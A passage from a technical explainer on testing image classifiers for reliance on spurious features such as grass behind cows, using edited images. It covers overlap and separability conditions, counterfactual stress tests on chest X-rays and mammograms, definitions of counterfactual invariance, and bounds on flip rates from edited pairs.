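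In the second experiment, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random place in each real photograph. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. The pasting method was the same for common and unusual pairs, so traces of the pasting are unlikely to explain the gap. These edits removed no scenery, so a classifier can lose accuracy after an edit without having relied on anything the edit removed.

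Qu and Xie then fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects. The gap on new pasted photographs shrank from 10 points to 1, but the link between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures barely changed. So a good result on one kind of edited picture may not hold even for another kind.

An auditor with access to the training data can count how often objects occur together in it before choosing an edit. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) calls a combination novel if each object occurs in the training data but the objects never occur together. By that definition, a cow in the sea may well be novel, but a cow on a dirt road is not.

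Sometimes an auditor wants to measure how a classifier reacts to novelty. A driver-assistance system has to recognise a cow on a motorway or in floodwater, even if few training pictures show one there. The drop of 0.49 then matters for both classifiers, but it shows that they miss cows in unusual places, which is a different finding from reliance on grass. More photographs of cows on bare ground would help the second classifier, while the first needs a wider range of scenes. A failure on a combination that cannot arise, such as an infant's ribs with the worn spine of an eighty-year-old, has no such practical importance.

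### Conditions from research on texts and pictures

Overlap also appears in research on how people react to texts and pictures. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. Their aim was to find out whether a military background raises the rating. Biographies that mention a military background also differ in education, family and length, so a plain comparison is confounded in the same way as a slice difference.

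Let X be the text, T the feature of interest (1 if the biography mentions military service) and U all the other features that influence the rating. The main conditions are:

1. Consistency: the observed rating is the one the reader would give that text however it reached them.
2. Random assignment: which text a reader gets is unrelated to how that reader would rate the texts.
3. The text alone determines T and U.
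4. Separability: the rating depends on the text only through T and U, U does not determine T, and changing T does not change U.

Separability is the central condition. For the biographies, it means roughly that one can imagine versions with and without military service that are otherwise alike. Imai and Nakamura prove that separability and the third condition together imply overlap, so researchers can estimate the effect without extrapolating.

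The first two conditions take almost no effort to meet when the outcome is a classifier's score, because the same fixed classifier scores both pictures in an edited pair. The third requires a definition of grass that viewers can apply to the picture.

Separability remains, and it can fail in two ways:

- **The other features fix the attribute.** If U includes "green ground with a blade-like texture", holding U constant leaves no room to remove the grass.
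- **The attribute changes the other features.** Tall grass hides a cow's hooves, so removing it reveals them. If visible hooves raise the score, the edit has changed U.

Both problems go away if the auditor counts the texture and the hidden hooves as part of the attribute, because the result is then the effect of tall grass including what it hides.

Imai and Nakamura simulated a violation by using two overlapping topics as T and U. Every method they tried did badly, including their own. They recommend estimating the probability of T=1 given U and treating values close to 0 or 1 as a warning sign. Such values matter because estimates from existing texts often weight each case by one over the probability of the version it has. If only 1% of side views show a cow off the grass, each of those pictures counts 100 times, and a few unusual ones can determine the estimate.

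On the voters' actual ratings, their method estimated that a military background adds 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods estimated −4.3 and +45.7 points, and for both, the estimated probability was below 0.01 or above 0.99 for all 5,291 observations. Nobody knows the true effect, but an increase of 46 points on a 100-point scale is hard to believe.

They also suggest checking separability directly by having a person or a language model alter only the feature, then seeing whether the estimated effect stays the same. The drawback is that people must rate the altered texts. When the rater is a classifier, the extra ratings take almost no effort, so an auditor can start with the altered versions.

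*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) extends the method to images, using 9,316 photographs of protests. People judge the night-time photographs more violent, but these also tend to show more fire, smoke and police. Imai and Nakamura reproduced each photograph with a diffusion model and represented it by the 16,384 numbers from which the model's last stage rebuilds the picture, instead of by its 786,432 pixel values. A neural network then condensed these numbers into a summary of the features other than night that predict perceived violence. After they adjusted for that summary, the effect of night was less than half of the raw difference. They had expected a small effect, because night can be changed to day without changing what the protesters do. Darkening the daytime photographs and asking people to judge them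 again would be a more direct test.

For images, Imai and Nakamura derive a consequence of separability that an auditor can look for in a collection:

supp(U | T=t) = supp(U)

The support, supp, is the set of values that can occur. The condition therefore requires every combination of other features that occurs to occur both by night and by day. Sharp shadows from the sun occur only by day, so the condition fails if they affect how violent a scene looks. In the cow pictures, it fails for a swimming cow, which never has grass under it.

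These studies avoid extrapolation by using existing texts and pictures. An auditor who edits images can fill in missing combinations, but then both models have to extrapolate, the editor to draw a scene for which it had few examples and the classifier to score it.

In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) define the effect using only existing data. They divide a text or image into the feature under study and a remainder, which is everything else about it. The effect compares two reweighted versions of the data, one giving more weight to high values of the feature and the other to low values. This requires that, among cases with the same remainder, both high and low values occur with at least some minimum probability.

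To search for influential features, they give each group of comparable cases a further weight of π(1 − π), where π is the feature's share in the group. If half the pictures in a group show grass, the weight is 0.25. If 99% do, it is about 0.01, so groups where nearly all or nearly none of the pictures have the feature hardly count. An auditor could use the same weights on edited pairs. The average would then depend mainly on cows in settings that sometimes have grass and sometimes don't, and would reveal little about cows in settings that nearly always have it.

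When the conditions fail because the remainder leaves out a property that changes along with the feature, the estimate describes what Wibisono and Wang call a "bundled policy", a change to several properties at once. An image edit with side effects is this kind of change.

Edited images can also help researchers estimate an effect without serving as the counterfactuals themselves. In *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) studied whether an influencer's skin tone affects the number of likes on 232,089 Instagram posts. They generated a version of each portrait with a different skin tone, but used the pairs only to teach a network which parts of its output reflect skin tone, so that they could remove those parts from the control variables. Because edited images may contain artefacts, they estimated the effect from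 real posts, which required them to assume overlap and no hidden confounding. After this correction, darker skin was associated with 522 fewer likes, a result of borderline statistical significance, compared with 1,455 fewer with a standard method. An auditor can run a classifier on the edited portrait, whereas the researchers could not observe how followers would have responded to it. The auditor therefore does not need to assume that there is no hidden confounding, but artefacts are a concern in both settings.

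### The same effect in another collection

Even without unusual combinations, an average effect can change from one collection of images to another. Suppose grass adds 0.2 to a classifier's score for side views of cows and nothing for front views. In a test set with 75% side views, the average effect is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. In deployment, with 25% side views, it is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

The average effect can also change sign. If grass lowered the score for front views by 0.1, the average effect would be 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.125 on the test set and 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.025 in deployment.

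The auditor can convert one figure into the other by measuring the effect separately for each kind of picture and averaging with the shares found in deployment:

average effect in deployment = Σ P_deployment(b) × effect(b)

This requires less than correcting a slice difference does, because the auditor needs to record only the features that change the size of the effect, not every feature that affects the score. Breed could strongly affect the score, but if grass adds 0.2 to every side view whatever the breed, the auditor doesn't need to know the distribution of breeds for this.

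The formula has its own overlap condition, which is that every kind of picture in deployment must occur in the test set. Suppose 20% of the deployed pictures come from drones and the test set has none. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average effect on drone pictures could be anything from −1 to 1. If the other 80% have an average effect of 0.05, they contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the overall average, which therefore lies between 0.04 − 0.2 = −0.16 and 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24. Editing a sample of the deployed pictures makes the formula unnecessary, and it needs no labels because the effect depends only on the scores.

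Accuracy also can't be predicted from an edit's effect on the score alone, because adding 0.05 to the score may push many cow images over the classifier's threshold or none, and a new setting changes more than the ground. Formal guarantees about accuracy in a new setting require further conditions on the classifier. The alternative is to compare predictions from edited images with results on real ones.

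### Edited X-rays against real ones

Medical classifiers often perform worse on a new scanner or a different group of patients, and hospitals often lack enough labelled images from the new setting to find out in advance. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared results on edited and real images to see whether edited images could stand in for the missing ones.

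They used two public collections. PadChest has over 160,000 chest X-rays, on which the classifiers had to detect pneumonia. EMBED has over 290,000 mammograms, which the classifiers had to sort into four categories of breast density. The comparison went as follows:

1. They trained classifiers on one group only, for example X-rays from Philips scanners or X-rays of men. They used three types of network and trained each three times from different random starting points.
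2. They trained a causal generator on images from all the groups, with the scanner as a cause of the image's appearance and, for X-rays, the patient's recorded sex as a second, independent cause. The generator received no labels for pneumonia or density.
3. The generator edited test images from the classifier's own group by abduction, action and prediction, for example to show how a Philips X-ray might have looked from the other manufacturer's scanner.
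4. They drew a matched cohort of real images from the other group. For X-rays, it had the same proportions of pneumonia and of four age bands as the original test set. For mammograms, they matched the four density categories.
5. For each classifier, they compared the change in performance on the edited images with the change on the matched real ones. The edited and real sets had the same size and the same mix of labels.

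Matching on pneumonia matters because average precision, the performance measure for X-rays, depends on how common the disease is. Average precision summarises how many of the X-rays a classifier ranks highest really show pneumonia. The measure for mammograms was the AUC, averaged over the density categories.

As a baseline, they changed the gamma (midtone brightness), contrast, overall brightness or sharpness of the test images, or blurred them, each at one fixed strength. Stress tests often use such changes. The "best simple change" below is whichever of the five tracked the real results most closely.

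| Change of group | Pairs of results | Correlation, edited images | Correlation, best simple change | Direction right, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both together | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | Weaker | 96% |

The classifiers performed substantially worse on Philips X-rays, which they had not seen before. The forecast from the edited images was off by 0.017 in average precision, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the simple changes. On X-rays from the other manufacturer, IDC, performance improved. Only the edited images predicted this improvement, but their forecast was off by 0.032, no better than the 0.031 for blurring.

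The mammography results are weaker. The edited images underestimated the drops in performance, most of all for the Senograph 2000D scanner. Their average error there was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 for the best simple change. They did much better for the Clearview scanner, with an average error of 0.003 against 0.013.

The correlation of 0.93 partly reflects the design. The 18 results for X-ray scanners come from nine classifiers moved to Philips, where performance fell, and nine moved to IDC, where it rose. Any test that predicts this difference will show a high correlation, even if it cannot predict which of the nine classifiers will lose the most performance. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the results, was 0.49 for the edited images and 0.13 for the best simple change. A test that ordered the two sets correctly but ranked the classifiers within each set at random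 would get about 81/153 = 0.53, because 81 of the 153 possible pairs are between the sets. The scanner result is therefore good evidence that edited images can show whether a change of scanner will help or hurt, but little evidence that they can identify the most robust classifier for a given scanner. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, higher than the difference between sets alone would be expected to give.

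The results within each experiment also share networks, training procedures and test images, so they are not independent. Stammel and colleagues therefore report no significance tests. Some of the matched X-ray sets contain few patients with pneumonia (54 in the smallest), which makes each measurement of average precision noisy.

The generator's training images included some from the target scanners and patient groups. The hospital therefore does not need to collect labels for the task, but the method cannot predict performance on a scanner from which nobody has images yet. The comparison with simple changes such as blurring is also uneven, because these changes use no information about the new scanner. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that these baselines do not represent every way of predicting performance. A stronger baseline would also learn from unlabelled images of the target group.

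### Good forecasts from impure edits

Agreement with real cohorts supports the premise that edited images can stand in for real ones, but it doesn't show that the edits changed only the scanner. Suppose the patients scanned on Philips machines have more pacemakers. The matched cohort would too, because patients were matched only on age and pneumonia. A generator that added pacemakers whenever it changed the scanner to Philips would then predict the real fall in performance better than one that changed only the scanner's characteristics, but it would exaggerate the scanner's effect.

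A hospital can use such a forecast, as it can use a slice difference, but an engineer correcting for the scanner cannot. Stammel and colleagues similarly note that their edits for recorded sex test sensitivity to whatever in the images is associated with it, which may include anatomy, how staff took the X-ray, and shortcuts.

X-raying the same patients on both scanners within a few days would help separate the two explanations. The pacemakers would be the same in both sets, so any remaining difference in performance would come from the scanner and how staff used it.

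## Counterfactual invariance and what data can show about it

A classifier with an average grass effect of zero may still respond to grass in every picture if grass raises some scores and lowers others. If the ground should not matter at all, an auditor may want to establish a stronger property, counterfactual invariance, which means that each picture would get the same prediction whatever the cow stood on. Ordinary photographs reveal little about this property because testing it requires comparing existing pictures with pictures that nobody took.

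### The definition and its weaker relatives

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, wanted to formalise a common test of language software. A tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and expects the predicted sentiment to stay the same. In the notation of the cow pictures, a classifier f is counterfactually invariant to A if

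f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) almost surely, for all values a and a′

"Almost surely" means that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. The individual effect of the attribute is then zero for essentially every picture, so the average effect, the mean absolute effect and the flip rate are zero too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the property for one sample x and its counterfactual version xₐ as f(x) = f(xₐ), which one can check using a picture and its edited version.

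The reverse does not hold. For the pale and dark cows, the average effect of grass was zero although every score moved by 0.2.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use a weaker property, which only requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same:

P(f(X(a)) = y | W = w) = P(f(X(a′)) = y | W = w)

Here W is a set of observed variables that the user chooses, and the choice determines how strict the condition is. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labelled two of the four cows "cow" on grass and two on sand, so the labels meet the condition if W is empty. They do not meet it if W is coat colour, because the classifier recognised both pale cows and neither dark one on grass, but one of each on sand.

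Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that invariance in Veitch and colleagues' sense implies the distributional version for every W, but the reverse is guaranteed only if W contains the prediction. It is enough for W to contain the image, since the image determines a fixed classifier's prediction. In their counterexample for other choices of W, as in the mirror model of the one-pixel picture, half the outcomes are 1 whichever value A has, yet changing A reverses every outcome.

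This is less artificial than it looks. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) constructs restaurant reviews from a verb phrase, such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. If positive and negative reviewers both use negation half the time, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but adding or removing the negation still reverses the sentiment.

The older concept of counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. It requires that

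P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

where Ŷ(a) is the prediction a person would get with attribute a, and x stands for everything else observed about that person. The formula compares distributions, but for a predictor with no randomness of its own it is equivalent to Veitch and colleagues' definition. Kusner and colleagues considered the stricter, almost-sure form and preferred theirs. Their reason concerns predictors that add fresh random noise for each value of A. The two outputs would then almost never be identical, although it is unclear that the noise is unfair to anyone.

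All these definitions concern the total effect of A, so an edit that makes a face older but keeps the hair colour tests a narrower property. Kusner and colleagues define a narrower version in which the user lists the causal routes that count as unfair. In their example, women apply to more competitive university courses than men. The user may accept that sex affects rejection through choice of course, but not that it affects the decision directly.

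### The part of the picture that the ground does not affect

Veitch and colleagues divide the input according to what affects it. For the cow pictures, the division would look like this:

| Part of the picture | Depends on the ground? | Depends on the animal? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected part | No | Yes | Shape of the head, pattern of the coat |
| Ground only | Yes | No | Texture of the grass |
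| Shared part | Yes | Yes | Hooves hidden in the grass, the cow's shadow |

They prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the unaffected part, and that such a part exists whenever the attribute has a limited list of values. The proof uses the fact that an invariant classifier gives the same output for X(0) and X(1), so someone with both versions could work out the output without knowing which one the camera took.

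The unaffected part can be a property of the image rather than a region of it. For example, both versions can show a cow facing left even if light from the sand has changed every pixel on the cow.

Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use the ground as well, because grass predicts cows in the training data. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two sources of such a link, confounding and selection. Confounding occurs, for example, when farmland makes both cows and grass more likely to appear in a picture. Selection occurs when a picture's label and attribute affect whether it enters the collection. For example, a website that accepts cow pictures only if they show a pretty meadow would link cows to grass even if cows stood equally often on every kind of ground.

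### Signs of invariance in ordinary data

Nobody can observe both versions of a real scene, but an invariant classifier's predictions show certain patterns in existing data. These patterns depend on whether the label causes the input (the anti-causal direction) or the input causes the label (the causal direction). Y is the label, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

In the anti-causal direction, the argument runs as follows:

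1. An invariant classifier uses only the unaffected part of the picture.
2. The animal produces that part, and the ground has no influence on it.
3. The unaffected part can therefore be linked to the ground only through the label, because some animals are found on grass more often than others.
4. Among pictures with the same label, that link disappears.

The sign of counterfactual invariance in the data is f(X) ⊥ A | Y. Among cows, the scores have the same distribution on grass and on sand, and the same is true among other animals. The scores can still depend on the ground overall, just as Goyal and colleagues' bar classifier ignored colour but still had a slice difference.

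Veitch and colleagues illustrate the causal direction, where X causes Y, with product reviews. X is the review's text, Y is readers' votes on whether the review was helpful, and A is its sentiment. The sentiment and the part of the text it doesn't affect both influence the votes, but nothing else in the model connects the two. If confounding is the only other link between sentiment and votes, a counterfactually invariant f must satisfy unconditional independence, f(X) ⊥ A.

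Looking only at pictures with the same label would be a mistake here, because it can create a link between the classifier's response and a feature it is invariant to. Suppose half of all pictures show a clear outline of a cow and half show grass, and the two are unrelated. Careless annotators label a picture "cow" whenever it shows either. A classifier that detects clear outlines is invariant to grass, so it responds to half of the pictures with grass and half of those without. Among pictures labelled "cow", it responds to half of those with grass but all of those without, because a picture without grass gets that label only if it shows a clear outline.

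The full theorem has three cases:

| How the data arose | Sign of an invariant classifier |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | Independent of A among inputs with the same label |
| Input causes label, with confounding but no selection | Independent of A overall |
| Input causes label, with selection but no confounding | Independent of A among inputs with the same label |

The last case also assumes that A has no influence on the label beyond the link that selection creates. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for classifiers whose data come from several sources, restates all three cases of the theorem.

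Fairness researchers call overall independence "demographic parity" and independence among cases with the same label "equalized odds". Veitch and colleagues conclude that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on how the data arose.

The signs also rely on an assumption that cow pictures easily violate. In the first collection of cow photographs, 75% of the pictures with grass were side views, compared with 25% of the others. Take a classifier with the rule

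score = 0.5 + 0.2 × side view

This rule ignores grass, so the classifier is counterfactually invariant. Its average score is still 0.65 on the pictures with grass and 0.55 on the rest. Comparing only pictures with the same label does not remove this gap, since all of them show cows. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory, which requires that the unaffected part have no link of its own to the attribute. Here the camera angle is linked to grass. An auditor who finds that a sign of invariance is absent has therefore not shown that the classifier responds to the attribute.

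### Does the animal or the photograph cause the label?

The label in a training set usually comes from a person who looked at the photograph, so the photograph may cause the label. This is so even though a camera records a cow because a cow was there, which suggests that photographs are anti-causal. *Causality matters in medical imaging* offers a practical test, under which an image causes its annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. Outlines that a doctor draws on a scan pass this test, but a laboratory result fails because editing the scan would not change it.

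By that test, most labels of cow photographs are causal, since erasing the cow would change what the annotator writes. Researchers have often drawn the arrow the other way, from label to image. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020), which uses cows and camels as its example, treats the animal as the cause of the pixels. According to a footnote, looking at a picture may also cause a person to label it, but this is a separate process. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists three opinions about handwritten digits: the label causes the image, the image causes the label, or hidden variables cause both. Eisenstein finds the same difficulty with text, where the label may be what the writer had in mind or what an annotator understood.

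In cow photographs, the animal and the ground produce the picture, and the annotator reads the label off the picture. If annotators are nearly always right, the label is a good substitute for the animal, and the anti-causal sign should hold approximately, meaning that an invariant classifier's scores do not depend on the ground among pictures with the same label. Across all pictures, the scores should be correlated with the ground even though the picture causes the label, because cows stand on grass more often than other animals do, so the part of the picture that the ground does not affect is still related to the ground. *Causality matters in medical imaging* likewise notes that researchers often treat images and labels with a common cause much like the anti-causal case.

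Annotators' mistakes can spoil the approximation. Suppose 100 pictures taken on sand show 20 cows and 80 other animals, and annotators miss 4 of these cows but none of the cows on grass. A perfect cow detector, which is exactly invariant to the ground, then outputs "cow" for 4 of the 84 sand pictures labelled "not a cow" (4.8%) and for none of the grass pictures with that label. The sign fails because the ground influenced the annotators.

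The way people assemble a collection can have the same result. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) compares ImageNet with a recreation made by selecting web pictures by their captions alone. The paper's causal diagrams are anti-causal for both collections, but the one for ImageNet has an added arrow from the image to the decision to include it. Suppose the people choosing pictures accepted blurry cows on grass but only sharp ones on sand. An invariant classifier would then score the cows on sand higher, because they are easier to recognise. Veitch and colleagues allow selection to depend on the label and the attribute, but not on the rest of the picture.

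The attribute can also be a cause or an effect of the object. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the example that roads cause cars to be present, while a car causes its own shadow. If the pasture is the reason the cow is there, the counterfactual picture without pasture may contain no cow. Strict invariance would then require the classifier to give the same output with and without the cow. An edit that replaces the pasture but keeps the cow tests a narrower property, which is usually the one auditors want.

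### Independence without invariance

Suppose the assumptions do hold and the classifier shows the right sign. Fawkes and Evans demonstrate how little follows, using a model with only two variables, each 0 or 1. To apply it to the cows, let A be grass and let the classifier answer "cow" or "not a cow". Every picture then belongs to one of four types:

| Type of picture | Answer on sand | Answer on grass | Share of pictures |
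|---|---|---|---|
| Never "cow" | Not a cow | Not a cow | λ |
| Always "cow" | Cow | Cow | 1 − 2p + λ |
| Follows the grass | Not a cow | Cow | p − λ |
| Opposes the grass | Cow | Not a cow | p − λ |

Here p is the share of pictures that get the answer "not a cow". It is the same on sand and on grass, so the prediction is independent of the ground. The data determine p but not λ, which can be any number that leaves all four shares at zero or above. The share of pictures whose answer does not depend on the ground is the sum of the first two rows:

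unchanged share = 1 − 2p + 2λ

With p = 0.5, this is 2λ, and λ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5:

| λ | Never "cow" | Always "cow" | Follows the grass | Opposes the grass | Unchanged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In every row, the classifier answers "cow" for half the pictures on sand and half the pictures on grass. No amount of unedited data could distinguish the rows, for the same reason that the flip rate in the one-pixel example was not identifiable. The classifier is invariant only if λ is 0.5.

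Fawkes and Evans extend this to larger models. For a binary classifier, no set of independences limits the share of unchanged predictions. Among all discrete models that satisfy the required independences, those with an invariant outcome have measure zero, as a single point does on a line.

The earlier limits on the flip rate still apply, because they depend only on how common each answer is. If the classifier outputs "cow" for only 10% of pictures on each ground, at most 20% of its answers can change, but this low limit does not show that its "cow" answers do not depend on grass.

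Veitch and colleagues had already stated that their signs are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and they tested how closely the two match in practice. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to the words "the" and "and" in clothing reviews, choosing the suffix so that it correlated with the star rating. Swapping the suffix gives an exact counterfactual, so they could count how often a swap changed the predicted rating. After they trained a language model to show the sign for the anti-causal direction, swaps changed only 1.4% of its predictions. Training for the sign can therefore bring a classifier close to invariance, perhaps because networks rarely learn responses that cancel as neatly as those in the table. However, the sign does not guarantee this, and Veitch and colleagues could measure how close the model came only because they could make the swaps.

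With stronger assumptions, independence does imply the distributional version of the property. Quinzan and colleagues assume that the causal graph is known and that the observed variables determine the noise uniquely, as in De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' work on identifiable counterfactuals. Under these assumptions, a prediction that is independent of A and W given a suitable set of other variables S has the same distribution for every value of A. They admit that nobody can test the noise assumption, and argue that any method with such a guarantee needs assumptions about as strong.

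This criterion cannot usefully establish full invariance for image classifiers. Full invariance needs a W that contains the image, so the prediction would have to be independent of the image given S. A classifier that receives only the image could meet that condition only if S already determined its output.

### When the ground affects every pixel

Kusner and colleagues observed that any predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A is counterfactually fair. Fawkes and Evans proved that, in almost all discrete causal models, the invariant functions are exactly those that use only unaffected variables. If A affects every variable, the only invariant functions are constants, such as a classifier that gives every picture a score of 0.5.

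The proof considers a classifier that uses some variable V that the attribute affects. The classifier is invariant only if the attribute never moves V between two values that produce different outputs. A typical model gives such a move a nonzero probability, which is enough to break exact invariance.

In a real scene, the ground may affect every pixel. Sand reflects more light onto the cow's belly, the camera shortens its exposure, and file compression alters the remaining pixels. Taken literally, the result would then rule out every useful classifier.

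However, "almost all" refers to models whose probabilities are picked at random, and the way light and cameras produce a photograph is not picked at random. In the earlier example, moving a cow from grass to sand raised the brightness of its belly from 0.35 to 0.55. A classifier that uses only the belly's brightness would respond to the ground. One that also uses the ground can subtract 0.2 whenever there is sand, which gives 0.35 in both cases. Its output then does not depend on the ground, although both of its inputs do, and the output still varies from cow to cow.

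Kusner and colleagues describe the same cancellation in car insurance. One racial group prefers red cars but drives no more aggressively than others, while aggressive drivers of any group also prefer red. In a linear model, a price based on the car's colour alone is unfair to that group, but adding race to the model makes the price fair because the race term removes the part of the colour preference unrelated to driving.

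Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, apply a more general form of this idea to methods that return a set of likely answers. They compute a version of each input for every value of the attribute and combine the versions' scores, for example by averaging them. The cow that scores 0.94 on grass and 0.41 on sand would get 0.675 from either photograph. Every version leads back to the same set of versions only if the noise can be recovered exactly from the input and its attribute, which they acknowledge may seem a strong assumption. With an image editor in place of the causal model, the two photographs would give the same average only if editing the sand picture back to grass restored the original.

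Small variations between images can break exact cancellation. If sand brightened some cows' bellies by 0.18 and others' by 0.22, subtracting 0.2 would leave errors of −0.02 and +0.02. If tall grass hid a calf completely in one scene out of a thousand, every classifier that can detect calves would have to change its answer in that scene. Fawkes and Evans's result implies that we should expect small failures like these, but it does not determine their size, so an auditor needs to know how often the prediction changes and by how much.

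### Counting changes in edited pairs

Edited pairs answer that question without a causal graph or labels, because the auditor sees both predictions for each picture. If the true flip rate is r, the probability that n independent pairs show no flip at all is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence makes this probability 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

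| Independent pairs, none of which changed | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If 5 of 1,000 pairs change, the upper limit on the rate of change is about 1%. In the example with p = 0.5, unedited pictures were consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%, however many the auditor collected.

The limit applies to the pairs that the auditor sampled and the values of the attribute that the edits produced. Several things can make it looser than it looks:

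- **Repeated photographs.** Ten edits of each of 100 photographs do not make 1,000 independent pairs. If whether a prediction changes depends entirely on the photograph, the limit is 3%.
- **Few replacements.** The definition covers every value of the attribute. A test that replaces grass with sand says nothing about snow, and a limit of 0.3% for each kind of ground takes 1,000 pairs for each.
- **Failed edits.** A picture that still shows grass cannot reveal a response to losing it. If 200 of the 1,000 edits failed, the other 800 give a limit of about 0.37%.
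- **Side effects.** If adding grass raises a score by 0.05 and the editor's smoothing lowers it by 0.05, the pair appears unchanged.

An edit's side effects can also flip the prediction of an invariant classifier. If the edit were perfect, a single flip would disprove exact invariance, but with a real editor the auditor first has to rule out side effects as the cause.

### How much change to allow

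Flips are easy to count, but the definition requires the scores themselves to be equal. Almost no edited pair would pass that test. An editor usually alters a few pixel values even when it changes nothing visible, and the score then moves in some decimal place. A test needs a tolerance, for instance

P(|f(X(a)) − f(X(a′))| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Under this condition, the score changes by at most ε in all but a fraction δ of pictures. If the auditor counts changes larger than ε instead of flips, the table of limits applies unchanged.

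The no-change edit gives a lower limit for ε, since every classifier would fail a tolerance smaller than the disturbance the editor itself causes. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the auditor edits 1,000 photographs. No-change edits move the score by more than 0.05 in 30 of them, and replacing the grass does so in 40. If the two counts came from separate sets of photographs, chance would produce a gap of 10 or more over one time in five, so this gap is no evidence that the ground matters. If the grass edits moved the score that much in 120 photographs, that would be evidence.

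How large ε can be depends on what the score is used for. If the score feeds a yes-or-no decision, a tolerance of 0.05 may be too large for pictures near the threshold. A tolerance this large can also hide a consistent effect. If grass raised every cow's score by 0.04, all 1,000 pairs would pass a test with ε = 0.05, but the average effect of 0.04 would show that the classifier responds to grass.

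## When counterfactual invariance is worth having

A classifier that is invariant to the ground cannot use any information the ground carries about the animal. Suppose half of the pictures show cows. In training, the animal's shape indicates the right label in 80% of pictures and the ground does so in 90%. One classifier relies on the ground and another on the shape.

| How often the ground agrees with the label | Accuracy, going by the ground | Accuracy, going by the shape |
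|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% (link reversed) | 10% | 80% |

The choice remains even if a classifier uses both cues. If the cues err independently, the ground gives odds of 9 to 1 and the shape only 4 to 1. A classifier that weighs them correctly for the training data therefore follows the ground whenever the two disagree, so it also scores 90% and 10%.

Invariance lowers accuracy by 10 points where the link holds and raises it by 70 where the link reverses, so relying on shape gives higher accuracy overall if more than one in eight of the classifier's pictures come from places where the link is reversed.

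### What the guarantee covers

The shape classifier scores 80% everywhere because the table changes only the link between the ground and the label. Veitch and colleagues formalize this restriction by calling two collections causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same share of each label, and differ only in the confounding or selection that links the label to the attribute. Cows may stand mostly on grass in one collection and mostly on sand in the other, but the way an animal and its surroundings produce a picture must be the same in both.

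Their theorem concerns the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability). This classifier is also the best invariant one on every compatible collection if any of these conditions holds:

1. The label causes the input.
2. The input causes the label, the link between label and attribute comes from selection and not from confounding, and the link is purely spurious.
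3. The input causes the label, the link comes from confounding and not from selection, it is purely spurious, and the confounder's influence on the label adds to that of the unaffected part of the input.

"Purely spurious" means that

Y ⊥ X | X*, A

where X* is the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. Once someone knows X* and the ground, the rest of the picture says nothing more about the label. A cow's shadow can break this condition, because it depends on the ground and also shows the shape of the cow.

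The proof for the first condition is short. The best invariant classifier outputs the probability of the label given X*. If the animal's shape looks like a cow in 80% of cow pictures and 20% of others, Bayes' rule gives

P(cow | cow-like shape) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the ground appears nowhere in the calculation.

The third condition needs its last clause because a confounder can change how X* relates to the label. Suppose readers find long reviews more helpful for books but less helpful for clothing. The relation between length and helpfulness then depends on the mix of products, so a classifier trained on one mix can be wrong about another even if it ignores sentiment.

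The requirement that the labels keep their shares is easy to violate. If only 10% of the pictures in a new collection show cows, the probability of a cow given a cow-like shape falls to 0.08 / 0.26 = 31%. The shape classifier still scores 80%, but answering "not a cow" every time would score 90%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the same conflict for methods that look for one predictor that is best in several collections at once. When the label causes the input and the label's frequency varies, Bayes' rule gives a different best predictor for each collection.

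This problem has a remedy that does not involve the ground or any new labels. In the new collection, 26% of the pictures show a cow-like shape. The share of cows p must satisfy

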